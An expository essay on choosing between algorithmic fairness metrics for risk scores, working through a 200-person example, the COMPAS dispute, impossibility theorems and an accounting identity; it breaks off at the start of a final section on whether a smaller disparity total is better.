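# Choosing between fairness metrics: what the mathematics fixes and what ethics must decide

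## The choice to be made and the terms it needs

A risk score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as a new arrest, a repaid loan or success in a job. Courts, lenders and employers use these scores to help decide whom to release, lend to or hire. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when the scores, and the decisions people make with them, treat groups fairly. Much of the field's work consists of measures, which are fractions that anyone with the data can compute for each group and compare.

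The measures conflict when the outcome is more common in one group than in another and the score is imperfect, as nearly all scores are. A given score then cannot correspond to the same chance of the outcome in both groups while errors also fall equally on both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a version of this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their result covers human judgments of risk as well as software, so abandoning the algorithm does not avoid the conflict. Anyone who relies on a score will leave some inequality between the groups, and someone has to decide which one. The 2016 paper makes no recommendation about that choice. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an equation for how much disparity there is to distribute, but it also leaves open which distribution is ethically right in a given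 domain.

The conflict became a public issue in May 2016, when ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, a news investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. *Machine Bias* found that among people with no new arrest, black defendants had been labeled higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that the label was about equally reliable for both races. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that the data supported both sides' figures.

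### The 200-person example

A small invented example shows how both sides can be right. Groups A and B have 100 people each, and the score takes only two values.

| Group | Score | People | Have the outcome | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| A | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| B | 0.2 | 80 | 16 | 64 |

The decision-maker flags everyone with a score of 0.8 and nobody with a score of 0.2. "Flagged" means only that a person's score falls on the high side of the cut-off. The term is neutral, since the outcome could be anything and so could the consequence of a flag.

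The example is simpler than real cases. Real scores take many values, and real populations contain more than two groups. The table records everyone's outcome, whereas a real lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In pretrial decisions, the action can even change the outcome, because a defendant in jail has little opportunity to be arrested on the street. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, mentions this complication and sets it aside. The outcome in the data is also always whatever somebody recorded. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but the data contain re-arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the defendant.

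### Reading the measures off the table

The base rate is the share of a group in whom the outcome occurs. It is 50% in A (40 + 10 out of 100) and 32% in B (16 + 16 out of 100). The table does not show why the rates differ. The cause could be past injustice, skewed recording or a difference that nobody would object to, and the arithmetic would be the same in each case.

A score has global calibration if, among all the people with score z, a share z have the outcome. The score in the table meets this condition, since 56 of the 70 people with a score of 0.8 have the outcome, which is 80%, and 26 of the 130 people with a score of 0.2 have it, which is 20%. Calibration within groups requires the same thing inside each group, and the score meets this condition too. Among people with a score of 0.8, 40 out of 50 in one group and 16 out of 20 in the other have the outcome, both 80%. Among people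 with a score of 0.2, the figures are 10 out of 50 and 16 out of 80, both 20%.

Global calibration does not guarantee calibration within groups. If the table instead showed the outcome for 36 of the 50 high scorers in A and all 20 in B, the total would still be 56 out of 70. The score of 0.8 would still be right on average, but 72% of the high scorers in A would have the outcome, compared with 100% in B. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a decision-maker who noticed this would have a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

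Some authors use "calibration" for a slightly weaker condition. Chouldechova requires only that, at each score, the outcome be equally frequent in every group, whatever that frequency is. This condition suits COMPAS, whose scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities.

Predictive parity is the yes-or-no counterpart of calibration. It holds if the same share of flagged people in each group have the outcome. In the example, that share is 80% in both groups. Scores can be calibrated within groups and still fail predictive parity, though the two look like the same test when there are only two scores. For example, a cut-off might flag people with scores of 0.6 and 0.9. If most flagged people in one group have 0.9 and most in the other have 0.6, the flag will be right more often in the first group, even though each score is perfectly calibrated in both.

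Error rates group people by their actual outcome, whereas the measures so far group them by prediction. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome who were flagged, which is 10 out of 50 in group A (20%) and 4 out of 68 in group B (5.9%). The false negative rate is the share of people *with* the outcome who were not flagged, which is 10 out of 50 in A (20%) and 16 out of 32 in B (50%).

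The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the false discovery rate, because both count mistaken flags but divide by different numbers. The false positive rate divides by the number of people without the outcome, and the false discovery rate divides by the number of people flagged. In B, 4 people are mistakenly flagged, so the false positive rate is 5.9% (4 out of 68) and the false discovery rate is 20% (4 out of 20). In A, both rates are 20%, but only because the number of people flagged happens to equal the number without the outcome, at 50 each. As Long explains, calibration counts mistaken flags as a share of predictions, while the false positive rate counts them as a share of true outcomes. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses the number of people flagged as the denominator when it defines the false positive rate. Under that definition, equal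 false positive rates would be the same thing as predictive parity, and that half of the COMPAS dispute would disappear.

Equalised odds requires both error rates to be the same in each group. The term comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which also defines a weaker condition, equal opportunity. This condition considers only people who have the outcome, so it requires only equal false negative rates. The example fails both conditions by a wide margin. Comparing overall accuracy would not reveal this, because the flag is wrong about 20 people in each group. Group A has 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, while group B has 4 false positives and 16 false negatives.

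Balance applies the idea of equalised odds to scores instead of flags. It requires people with the same outcome to have the same average score in each group. Among people who have the outcome, the average score is 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B. Among those who do not, it is 0.32 in A and about 0.24 in B. So people in A get higher scores, on average, than people in B with the same outcome. When there are only two possible scores, balance holds exactly when the error rates are equal. A score with many values could have equal averages and still produce unequal error rates at a particular cut-off, so balance is the weaker requirement.

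That leaves demographic parity, also called statistical parity. It requires the same share of each group to be flagged, or to receive the benefit, whatever the base rates. The shares here are 50% and 20%. Hardt and colleagues point out that even a perfect predictor can violate demographic parity, because the metric doesn't depend on outcomes. A perfect predictor in this example would flag 50 people in A and 32 in B.

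### When a flag hurts and when it helps

Suppose the outcome is re-arrest and the court detains everyone who is flagged. Then group A has reason to complain, because the court detains 10 of its 50 members who would not have been re-arrested, compared with 4 of 68 such members in group B.

Now suppose that the outcome is repayment and flagged applicants get loans. The numbers are the same, but the complaint comes from group B, because half of the people in B who would have repaid are refused (16 out of 32), compared with a fifth in A (10 out of 50). Likewise, if the outcome is success in a job and the employer hires the flagged applicants, half of the people in B who would have done the job well are rejected.

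| Measure | Group A | Group B | Worse off if a flag means detention | Worse off if a flag means a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged people who have the outcome | 80% | 80% | neither | neither |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% | A | B, arguably |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% | A | B |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% | A | B |

The "arguably" is there because a false positive in lending is a loan to someone who fails to repay it. The borrower receives the money but later defaults, so whether B is worse off with fewer such loans depends on how much defaulting harms the borrower.

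Scores for re-arrest do not always burden the people they flag. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use such scores to direct efforts at reducing risk, so a high score may bring a benefit. *Case Study* (2020) concerns one such project, which used predictions of repeat misdemeanours to offer people social services. The worry there is about people who could have used the help and did not get it. In the 200-person example, those people are again mostly in group B, even though the outcome is re-arrest. Whether being flagged is a burden or a benefit therefore depends on what the decision-maker does to flagged people, and the name of the outcome is only a rough guide to that.

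Long extends the point with an imaginary programme that pays cash to everyone at high risk of re-arrest. In the COMPAS data, black defendants have a higher base rate and a higher false positive rate than white defendants. To equalise the false positive rates, the programme would have to require a higher risk score to pay black defendants than white defendants. This rule looks protective when a flag means jail, but here it would deny some black defendants money they would otherwise receive.

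*Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing scores for bias, turns the distinction into a rule of thumb. If the intervention is punitive, the auditor should compare false positive rates and false discovery rates. If it is assistive, the auditor should compare false negative rates and false omission rates (the share of unflagged people who have the outcome). This is sensible advice, but it doesn't get the auditor to a single measure. On the punitive side, the false discovery rates in the example are equal (both 20%), but the false positive rates differ (20% and 5.9%). On the assistive side, the false omission rates are equal (both 20%), but the false negative rates differ (20% and 50%). An auditor who knows whether a flag hurts or helps therefore knows which mistakes matter, but still has to decide what to divide them by, which was the original dispute.

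The names of the errors also depend on which prediction an author calls positive. In this example, the positive prediction is always a flag. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper about systems that warn universities which students may fail, instead treats predicted success as positive, so a false positive is a struggling student whom the system misses. The paper tells readers who are used to "positive" meaning "flagged" to transpose the terms. The same difference can arise in lending, where one bank may predict repayment and another default. Anyone comparing false positive rates across two documents should first check which prediction each one calls positive.

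### Two legal terms and an order of work

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

In the example, a separate cut-off for each group would raise the question of disparate treatment, because two people with the same score could then get different decisions on account of their group. A single cut-off that gives jobs to 50% of A and 20% of B would raise the question of disparate impact. The gap alone would not settle it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a plaintiff must also show that a specific practice caused a substantial gap, and the defendant may then justify the practice. (Computer scientists often use "disparate impact"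 more loosely, for any policy that unintentionally falls harder on one group.)

Constitutional claims require intentional discrimination. Disparate-impact claims exist only under certain statutes, including those on employment, lending and housing, and federal agencies have been stopping their enforcement. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission ended its own enforcement in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). The 2025 executive order that led to these changes did not end private plaintiffs' ability to sue, as the Congressional Research Service noted at the time.

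Someone who has to choose a measure, or judge another person's choice, can start with the arithmetic, which shows how far a gap on one measure forces gaps on the others and therefore which combinations are impossible. The next question is whether the arithmetic alone is enough to settle the choice. If it isn't, each measure needs an argument in its favour, and the arguments for calibration, equal error rates and demographic parity have to be weighed against their objections one at a time. An alternative is to begin with what an institution owes the people it scores and work back to a measure from there. The next step is to consider these arguments in criminal justice, hiring and lending, where being flagged has different consequences and the law differs. The remaining question is who has the authority to choose, since the person who sets the cut-off is rarely the one who lives with the result.

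## Calculating how the disparities are tied together

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute took their figures from the same table of counts, and the counts limit one another. Chouldechova put the limit into a formula that holds for any yes-or-no flag in any group:

> FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of its flagged members who have the outcome. Predictive parity means the groups have equal PPVs.

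The formula follows from counting. In a group of 100 people, 100p have the outcome, and the rule flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the number of mistaken flags by the 100(1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate. In the 200-person example, this is 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.32/0.68 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.5 = 0.059 for group B, which matches the table.

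Suppose the PPV stays at 80% in both groups and the false negative rates must also be equal, say 20%. A's false positive rate stays at 20% and B's comes out at 9.4%. Choosing a different shared false negative rate changes both numbers but not their ratio of 2.125, because the groups then differ only in p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, the re-arrest rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.63. The actual ratio was nearer two, partly because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for black defendants. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because the formula applies at any cut-off where predictive parity holds.

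### Two equations with one solution

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the matching result for scores. Their theorem concerns three conditions: calibration within groups, balance among people who have the outcome, and balance among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short enough to run on the example. If a score is calibrated within a group, the scores of the group's members add up to the number of members who have the outcome. A's scores add up to 50 (50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2) and B's to 32. Now let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, which gives one equation per group:

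> A: 50x + 50y = 50
>
> B: 68x + 32y = 32

The first equation gives x = 1 − y. Substituting that into the second leaves 36y = 36, so y = 1 and x = 0. This means everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would describe the same line and many pairs of x and y would satisfy both.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they don't guarantee them. A score can still treat two groups with identical base rates very differently, even though the arithmetic doesn't require it to.

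### From an impossibility to a sum

The theorem establishes that at least one condition must fail, but not by how much. Elzayn and Goldin calculate the amount. Their derivation requires only global calibration and relies mainly on one standard result, the law of total covariance.

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. When one of them is group membership, the covariance is the difference between the groups' averages, multiplied by A's share of the population and by B's share. In the example, each share is a half and the base rates differ by 0.18, so the covariance between outcome and group is 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045. Under the law of total covariance, if you sort a population into classes, the overall covariance equals the average covariance inside the classes plus the covariance between the class averages.

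Write Y for the outcome (1 or 0), Z for the score and G for the group (1 for A, 0 for B).

First, sort people by score. The covariance of Y and G inside the score classes shows whether, among people with the same score, the outcome is more common in one group. Elzayn and Goldin use it as their measure of net miscalibration. The part between classes simplifies, because global calibration makes the average outcome at score z equal to z, and what remains is the covariance between score and group:

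> Cov(Y, G) = net miscalibration + Cov(Z, G)

Second, sort the same people by outcome and split the last term again. The covariance of Z and G inside the outcome classes shows whether people with the same outcome get higher scores in one group, which is net imbalance:

> Cov(Z, G) = net imbalance + Cov(average score in each outcome class, A's share of each outcome class)

The rest is tidying up. There are only two outcome classes, so a covariance between class averages is just the variance of Y times the two differences between the classes. Call those differences S, for how much higher the average score is among people with the outcome, and D, for how much larger A's share is among them. The last covariance is then Var(Y) × S × D, and by the same rule Cov(Y, G) is Var(Y) × D. Combining the two steps gives

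> net imbalance + net miscalibration = Var(Y) × (1 − S) × D

Global calibration does one more job here. It makes Var(Y) × S equal to the variance of the score, and Var(Y) minus the variance of the score is the mean-squared error, the average squared distance between a person's score and their outcome. So the identity is

> net imbalance + net miscalibration = mean-squared error × [P(A | outcome) − P(A | no outcome)]

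In the example, the mean-squared error is 0.16. Group A supplies 50 of the 82 people with the outcome (61.0%) and 50 of the 118 without it (42.4%), a difference of 0.186. Multiplying the error by this difference gives 0.0298. Elzayn and Goldin call this product the total unfairness budget, a name that is accurate only if the sum measures unfairness.

Each term on the left is a gap between the groups (A minus B) times a weight. For imbalance among people with the outcome, the gap is the difference in average score, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. The weight is the share of the population who have the outcome, times A's share of those people, times B's share, which is 0.41 × 50/82 × 32/82 = 0.0976. For people without the outcome, the gap is 0.085 and the weight is 0.1441. Miscalibration works the same way, with one gap and one weight for each score. A gap therefore counts for more when it affects many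 people and when both groups are well represented among them. The weight is zero at a score that only members of A receive.

Both terms are called "net" because a gap that favours A at one score can cancel a gap that favours B at another. Elzayn and Goldin do not claim that such offsets are ethically acceptable, and they point out that a regulator could instead limit the largest gap or the sum of the absolute gaps.

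The 2016 theorem follows in one step. If a score is calibrated within groups and balanced in both outcome classes, every gap on the left is zero, so the product on the right must be zero. Either the mean-squared error is zero, meaning prediction is perfect, or A makes up the same share of both outcome classes, which happens only when the base rates are equal.

### Three rules for the same 200 people

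The first rule, the original one, keeps the calibrated score and flags everyone at 0.8. It makes 40 mistakes, 14 false positives and 26 false negatives. Miscalibration is zero, so the whole 0.0298 is imbalance. People with the outcome account for 0.0176 of it (0.18 × 0.0976), and people without it account for 0.0122 (0.085 × 0.1441).

The second rule achieves equalised odds by randomising, the method that Hardt and colleagues introduced. In A, it flags each person with a score of 0.8 with probability 25/37 (about 68%) and nobody else. In B, it flags everyone with a score of 0.8 and each person with a score of 0.2 with probability 3/37 (about 8%). The expected counts are:

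| Group | Flagged, outcome | Flagged, no outcome | Not flagged, outcome | Not flagged, no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27.0 | 6.8 | 23.0 | 43.2 |
| B | 17.3 | 9.2 | 14.7 | 58.8 |

Both groups now have a false positive rate of 13.5% and a true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome who are flagged) of 54.1%. This rule makes about 54 mistakes, roughly 16 false positives and 38 false negatives. No other rule based on these scores and group membership equalises both error rates with fewer mistakes.

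Elzayn and Goldin put a flag into the identity by turning it into a score. Each flagged person's score is the share of all flagged people who have the outcome, and each unflagged person's score is the same share among unflagged people. Here the two scores are 0.735 and 0.270. The mean-squared error rises to 0.196 and the total rises to 0.0365, all of which is miscalibration. Among flagged people, 80% of those in A and 65% of those in B have the outcome. Among unflagged people, 35% of those in A and 20% of those in B do.

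The third rule gives everyone the same score, the overall base rate of 0.41. People with the same outcome therefore have the same average score in both groups, so there is no imbalance. But 0.41 is too low for A and too high for B. The mean-squared error is 0.242 and the total is 0.0450, all of it from miscalibration. Because everyone has the same score, a cut-off must flag everyone or no one. Flagging no one makes 82 mistakes, 50 in A and 32 in B.

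| Rule | Mistakes | Net imbalance | Net miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score, flag at 0.8 | 40 | 0.0298 | 0 | 0.0298 |
| Equalised odds by randomising | about 54 | 0 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| 0.41 for everyone | 82 | 0 | 0.0450 | 0.0450 |

The calibrated score's total of 0.0298 should be compared with 0.0450, the total for a score containing no information in this population. The calibrated score's total is about a third lower, but its imbalance is 0.0298 rather than zero, so someone who cares only about imbalance would consider the better predictor worse. When Elzayn and Goldin describe accuracy and fairness as complements, they are referring to the total, and parts of it can move the other way.

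### Where demographic parity fits

Demographic parity doesn't appear in the identity, but the first step of the proof covers it. In that step, the score gap between the groups plus net miscalibration equals the base-rate gap, where each term is a covariance. In the example, the base-rate gap is 0.0450 under any globally calibrated score. The score gap and net miscalibration are 0.0450 and zero under the first rule, 0.0085 and 0.0365 under the second, and zero and 0.0450 under the third.

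The equation has no term for prediction error, so a more accurate score does not reduce the conflict between calibration and demographic parity. If the groups have the same average score, the entire base-rate gap appears as miscalibration, however accurate the predictor is. Greater accuracy does reduce the total disparity that must be split between violations of calibration and of balance.

Suppose the decision-maker flags 35 people in each group. In A, 35 of the 50 high scorers are chosen at random. In B, all 20 high scorers are flagged, along with 15 low scorers chosen at random. This rule makes 58 mistakes on average. The false positive rate is 14% in A and 23.5% in B, so the imbalance now disadvantages B if a flag means detention. Net miscalibration is 0.0450 and net imbalance is −0.0068, for a total of 0.0382. Judged by the total alone, this rule looks better than giving everyone 0.41,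 but its total is lower partly because the negative imbalance offsets some of the miscalibration.

Flagging equal shares of each group also conflicts with equal error rates, as Kleinberg and colleagues observed. If a rule flags people with the outcome at the same rate in both groups, and people without it at a lower rate that is also the same in both, it will flag a larger share of the group where the outcome is more common. The shares are equal only if people with and without the outcome are flagged at the same rate, and then the flag does not help predict the outcome.

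### The identity on real data

Elzayn and Goldin ran experiments on four public datasets. They defined groups by race in COMPAS, by sex in US census records, where the models predicted income above $50,000, and by age in both German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. They left the group variable out of the models' inputs and recalibrated each model so that global calibration held.

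In the first experiment, they trained four kinds of model on a growing number of features. The measured total fell as accuracy improved and stayed close to the predicted line in all four datasets. This agreement was almost guaranteed, because the identity is algebraic, but the experiment does show that finite samples and sorting scores into 20 bins add little error. The split between imbalance and miscalibration also shifted as features were added, and some terms changed sign, which the algebra does not determine.

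In the second, more informative experiment, Elzayn and Goldin tested existing tools for making models fairer, from the software libraries FairLearn and AI Fairness 360. Mostly, the tools reduced one disparity but increased another and lost accuracy, so the total grew. If a tool had reduced one disparity without losing accuracy, the total would have stayed the same and only its division would have changed. Elzayn and Goldin also trained models with a penalty on imbalance, and heavier penalties increased both the miscalibration and the total. When they penalised only the imbalance among people with the outcome, the imbalance among people without it also improved in some datasets. On COMPAS, the imbalance among people without the outcome moved so far that it changed sign.

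*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for adjusting scores towards any mixture of mutually exclusive fairness criteria that the user chooses. If the adjusted score is globally calibrated, the identity still limits which mixtures are available.

The main limit on the identity is that it requires global calibration, which developers often impose after training and which can fail when the score is used on a new population. The identity also covers only two groups at a time, and it takes the recorded outcomes as given, so any bias in the records affects every term.

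### Outcomes with more than two values

If a lender predicts what fraction of a loan an applicant will repay, instead of whether the applicant will default, the identity takes a more general form. The total becomes the covariance, across outcome levels, between group A's share of the people at each level and the average amount by which the score falls below that level. This covariance can be zero even when the score is imperfect and the groups differ.

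Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which calibration and balance both hold even though the two groups have different average outcomes. Outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone in the lower half gets a score of 0.25 while everyone in the upper half gets 0.75. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The average outcome is 0.7 in that group and 0.3 in the other. Calibration holds because people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups, and balance holds because people with the same outcome always get the same score.

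Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the impossibility returns if a group's share moves in only one direction as the outcome rises and average scores never rise faster than the outcomes themselves. The example meets the first condition but fails the second at the midpoint, where the score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 while the outcome barely changes. Predictions usually vary less than the outcomes they predict, so a real score may well meet the second condition. The example is therefore better read as showing a gap in the theorem than as a guide to designing scores.

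Accuracy is also less closely tied to the total. Removing random noise from the scores of people with the same outcome lowers the mean-squared error but leaves the total unchanged. A more accurate score can even have a larger total.

### How far the conflict can be loosened

In practice, the measures only need to match approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but their result doesn't quantify "approximately". *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a bound that anyone can calculate. The base-rate gap times a group's mean absolute error cannot exceed the calibration gap plus a weighted sum of the two balance gaps. For group A in the example, the product is 0.18 × 0.32 = 0.058. The sum for the original score is 0.115, about twice that minimum, so the bound allows somewhat smaller gaps at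 the same accuracy, but not negligible ones.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic. They counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that were possible if each measure could differ between two groups by up to a set margin. On their grid, the number of combinations rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a margin of ten percentage points. With a margin of five points, they found many combinations for groups whose base rates differed by up to 20 points. They then searched five real datasets for a set of people to flag that would keep the groups within a small margin of each other on all three measures. They found such a set for 29 of the 32 pairings of a dataset's outcome with a sensitive attribute.

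This evidence is weaker than it looks because the search chose whom to flag with everyone's outcome already known, which no predictor can do. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would make the same choices. Some of the successes also depend on flagging very few people. In a diabetes dataset with base rates of 90% and 45%, solutions existed only when the rule flagged between 5% and 10% of people. Flagging so few people pushes both error rates close to their extremes in both groups, which keeps the gaps between the groups small.

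The size of the base-rate gap doesn't reliably predict whether a task has solutions either. One of the failures had base rates of 4.3% and 10.7%, a gap of only 6.4 points, while a task with groups more than 20 points apart had solutions over a wide range. Chouldechova's formula may explain this, because it depends on the ratio of the groups' odds, and a gap of a few points produces a large ratio when the outcome is rare.

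The 200-person example does have a rule that passes a five-point test using only the scores. It flags each high scorer in A with probability 63%, and in B every high scorer plus each low scorer with probability 2%. The results are:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 12.6% | 7.8% |
| True positive rate | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| PPV | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| Share of unflagged people who have the outcome | 36.2% | 20.0% |

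The first three rows pass. Most of the disparity has moved to the fourth row, which Bell and colleagues don't constrain. That row now has a gap of 16 points, where the original flag had none. The rule makes about 52 mistakes, nearly as many as exact equalised odds, and its total is 0.0357.

Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, add demographic parity to the list. Their method moves people between score bins at random, with probabilities that differ by group, and searches for the smallest changes that keep all the criteria within set tolerances. They report improvements on several criteria at once with little loss of performance. But the tolerances apply to each bin separately, so with ten bins and a tolerance of two points, the share of each group in the top five bins could differ by ten points.

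Giving up one of the error conditions also eases the conflict. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, proved that calibration within groups is compatible with one equal error rate, or one weighted combination of the two, but that adding a second forces perfect prediction. Their error rates are averages of scores, so an equal false positive rate here means balance among people without the outcome. To equalise the error, they replace the scores of randomly chosen members of the group with the lower error with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated but carry less information. Pleiss and colleagues themselves call this unsatisfactory, because it equalises the groups by making predictions worse for one of them.

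In the 200-person example, raising B's average score among people without the outcome to A's 0.32 requires giving all 100 members of B a score of 0.32, so the score no longer distinguishes between them. The gap among people with the outcome doubles from 0.18 to 0.36, and the total rises to 0.0351. On the COMPAS data, even replacing every score would not be enough. Pleiss and colleagues found that matching the false positive rates would require a score for white defendants that was worse than giving them all the group's base rate. The method did equalise false negative rates between men and women in income data, but it widened the false positive gap. It changed little in a heart-disease dataset, because the weighted cost of errors was already nearly equal between age groups.

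Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, reached the opposite result on COMPAS, achieving both calibration within groups and equal false positive and false negative rates. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out meeting both conditions with a single output. Pleiss and colleagues equalise average scores, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar calibrate the scores and equalise the error rates of the *decisions* that a cut-off produces.

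They also give a simple test of when this works. A set of flags can come from a calibrated score with a common cut-off if, in each group, the outcome rate is at least the cut-off among flagged people and below it among everyone else. The new scores equal these outcome rates. Under the equalised-odds rule from earlier, they are 0.80 for flagged people and 0.35 for the rest in A, and 0.65 and 0.20 in B. The rule therefore passes for any cut-off between 0.35 and 0.65, and a cut-off of 0.5 produces exactly the equal error rates in the table of counts. A court that detained only people with at least a 70% risk could not use this solution, because no informative equalised-odds flag built from these scores has a PPV above 65% in B.

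The scores themselves are still unbalanced. People in A score 0.15 higher on average than people in B with the same outcome, and the total for the new scores is 0.0355. The mistakes are the same 54 as before. About 16 people in A whose original score was 0.8 now share a score of 0.35 with the low scorers. That score is calibrated only because the two are mixed together. A decision-maker who could still see the original scores would have a reason to go back to them.

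For COMPAS, Reich and Vijaykumar used a cut-off of 0.54. They also simulated a lender, using survey data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. In this simulation they equalised only the true positive rate, the share of creditworthy applicants who would get a loan. With the most accurate score, that share was 79.5% for more educated applicants and 66.1% for less educated ones. Their method brought both to 72.7% and raised the lender's loss, on their scale, from 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving sensitive features out of the data, a common alternative, produced lower shares for both groups (60.3% and 51.8%) and a higher loss (0.591).

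## Why the calculation does not make the choice

The simulated lender could give creditworthy applicants from both education groups the same chance of a loan, at a small cost to itself. No calculation so far shows whether it should. Elzayn and Goldin accept this limit on their own result, which they call "descriptive rather than normative". The reasons for the limit form a short argument:

1. Every globally calibrated score satisfies the accounting identity.
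2. An equation that every candidate satisfies gives no reason to prefer one candidate to another.
3. Ranking the candidates therefore requires a judgment about how much each disparity matters.
4. The identity's own weights do not supply that judgment, because they come from population counts.
5. So the identity does not settle which score is ethically best.

The opening premise is a theorem, at least for two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. Requiring global calibration rules out some scores, but not the ones people argue about. All three rules for the 200 people satisfy the identity once we convert their flags to scores.

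The equation gives no reason to prefer one rule, though this is less obvious because the three rules have different totals (0.0298, 0.0365 and 0.0450). Ranking them by total makes sense only if the sum gives each disparity the right weight, so the weights need checking first.

### What the weights count

Suppose group A keeps the same 100 people, but group B now has 1,900, with the same mix of scores and outcomes as before. Group A is now 5% of the population, but nothing has changed for its members. A court that detains everyone it flags still detains 20% of the people in A who would not have been re-arrested, compared with 5.9% in B. The gaps in average score are still 0.18 among people with the outcome and 0.085 among people without it. However, the weight on the first gap falls from 0.0976 to 0.0231, and the weight on the second falls from 0.1441 to 0.0241. The weighted total drops from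 0.0298 to 0.0062, about a fifth of what it was.

Someone who wants to limit the harm per head of population has a reason to give a small group less weight, because the court now wrongly detains 10 members of A in a population of 2,000 instead of 200. But a member of A who objects to being treated worse than people in B has the same complaint in both populations. The weights fit the first view because of how covariance is defined.

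The weights also fix how much each kind of error counts relative to the other. In the 200-person example, a one-point gap among people without the outcome counts about one and a half times as much as a one-point gap among people with it (0.1441 against 0.0976). This ratio is the same whether a flag leads to jail, a loan or a job, because it depends only on the number of people from each group in each outcome class. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) makes a related criticism of the standard measures built from counts of correct and mistaken predictions: anyone who uses them implicitly assumes that a positive decision does the same good or harm to people with and without the outcome.

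Even the choice between a difference and a ratio can change which disparity ranks as worse. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that this apparently innocuous choice can change how much unfairness an auditor measures. In the example, the false negative rates differ by 30 points and the false positive rates by only 14. But the false positive disparity is larger as a ratio: the rate is 3.4 times as high in A as in B, while the false negative rate is 2.5 times as high in B as in A. An auditor who wants to fix the worse disparity first has to choose which measure to use.

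Elzayn and Goldin give ethical reasons for caring about each term. When a score is miscalibrated, decisions based on it are less justified for one group than for the other. Imbalance conflicts with horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should get the same treatment. For both faults, a larger gap is generally worse than a smaller one. These reasons are enough to rank two scores that differ on a single measure, but not to decide how much worse a score may be on one measure in return for a given improvement on another.

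A more general principle doesn't settle the choice either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "treat like cases alike" supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute. It could mean that people who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend.

### Disparities that cancel, and the word "unfairness"

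The sum is signed, so a rule can have no net imbalance and still make more errors of both kinds in one group. Suppose the decision-maker flags every high scorer in both groups, plus 27% of the low scorers in B, chosen at random. The false positive rate is then 20% in A and 31% in B, and the false negative rate is 20% in A and about 37% in B. The net imbalance is still almost zero, because B's extra false positives raise its average score among people without the outcome, while its extra false negatives lower its average among people with it.

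The disparity still appears in the identity as miscalibration of about 0.035, because 80% of flagged people in A have the outcome, compared with 49% in B. But a regulator who set a limit on net imbalance would approve this rule.

Calling the sum a "total unfairness budget" also assumes that both sides of the COMPAS dispute are right about what counts as unfairness, and in the proportions given by the weights. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that none of the usual statistical criteria, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness. If that is right, the imbalance of the original score is not itself unfairness, and the score's "unfairness" on these measures is zero rather than 0.0298. Someone who thinks that only error rates matter would instead give a zero to the equalised-odds rule. On either view, the total includes a quantity that does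 not measure unfairness.

### Whether a smaller total is better

Elzayn and Goldin's claim that accuracy and fairness are "complements" depends on treating a smaller total as better. If it is, the calculation does rank the rules.

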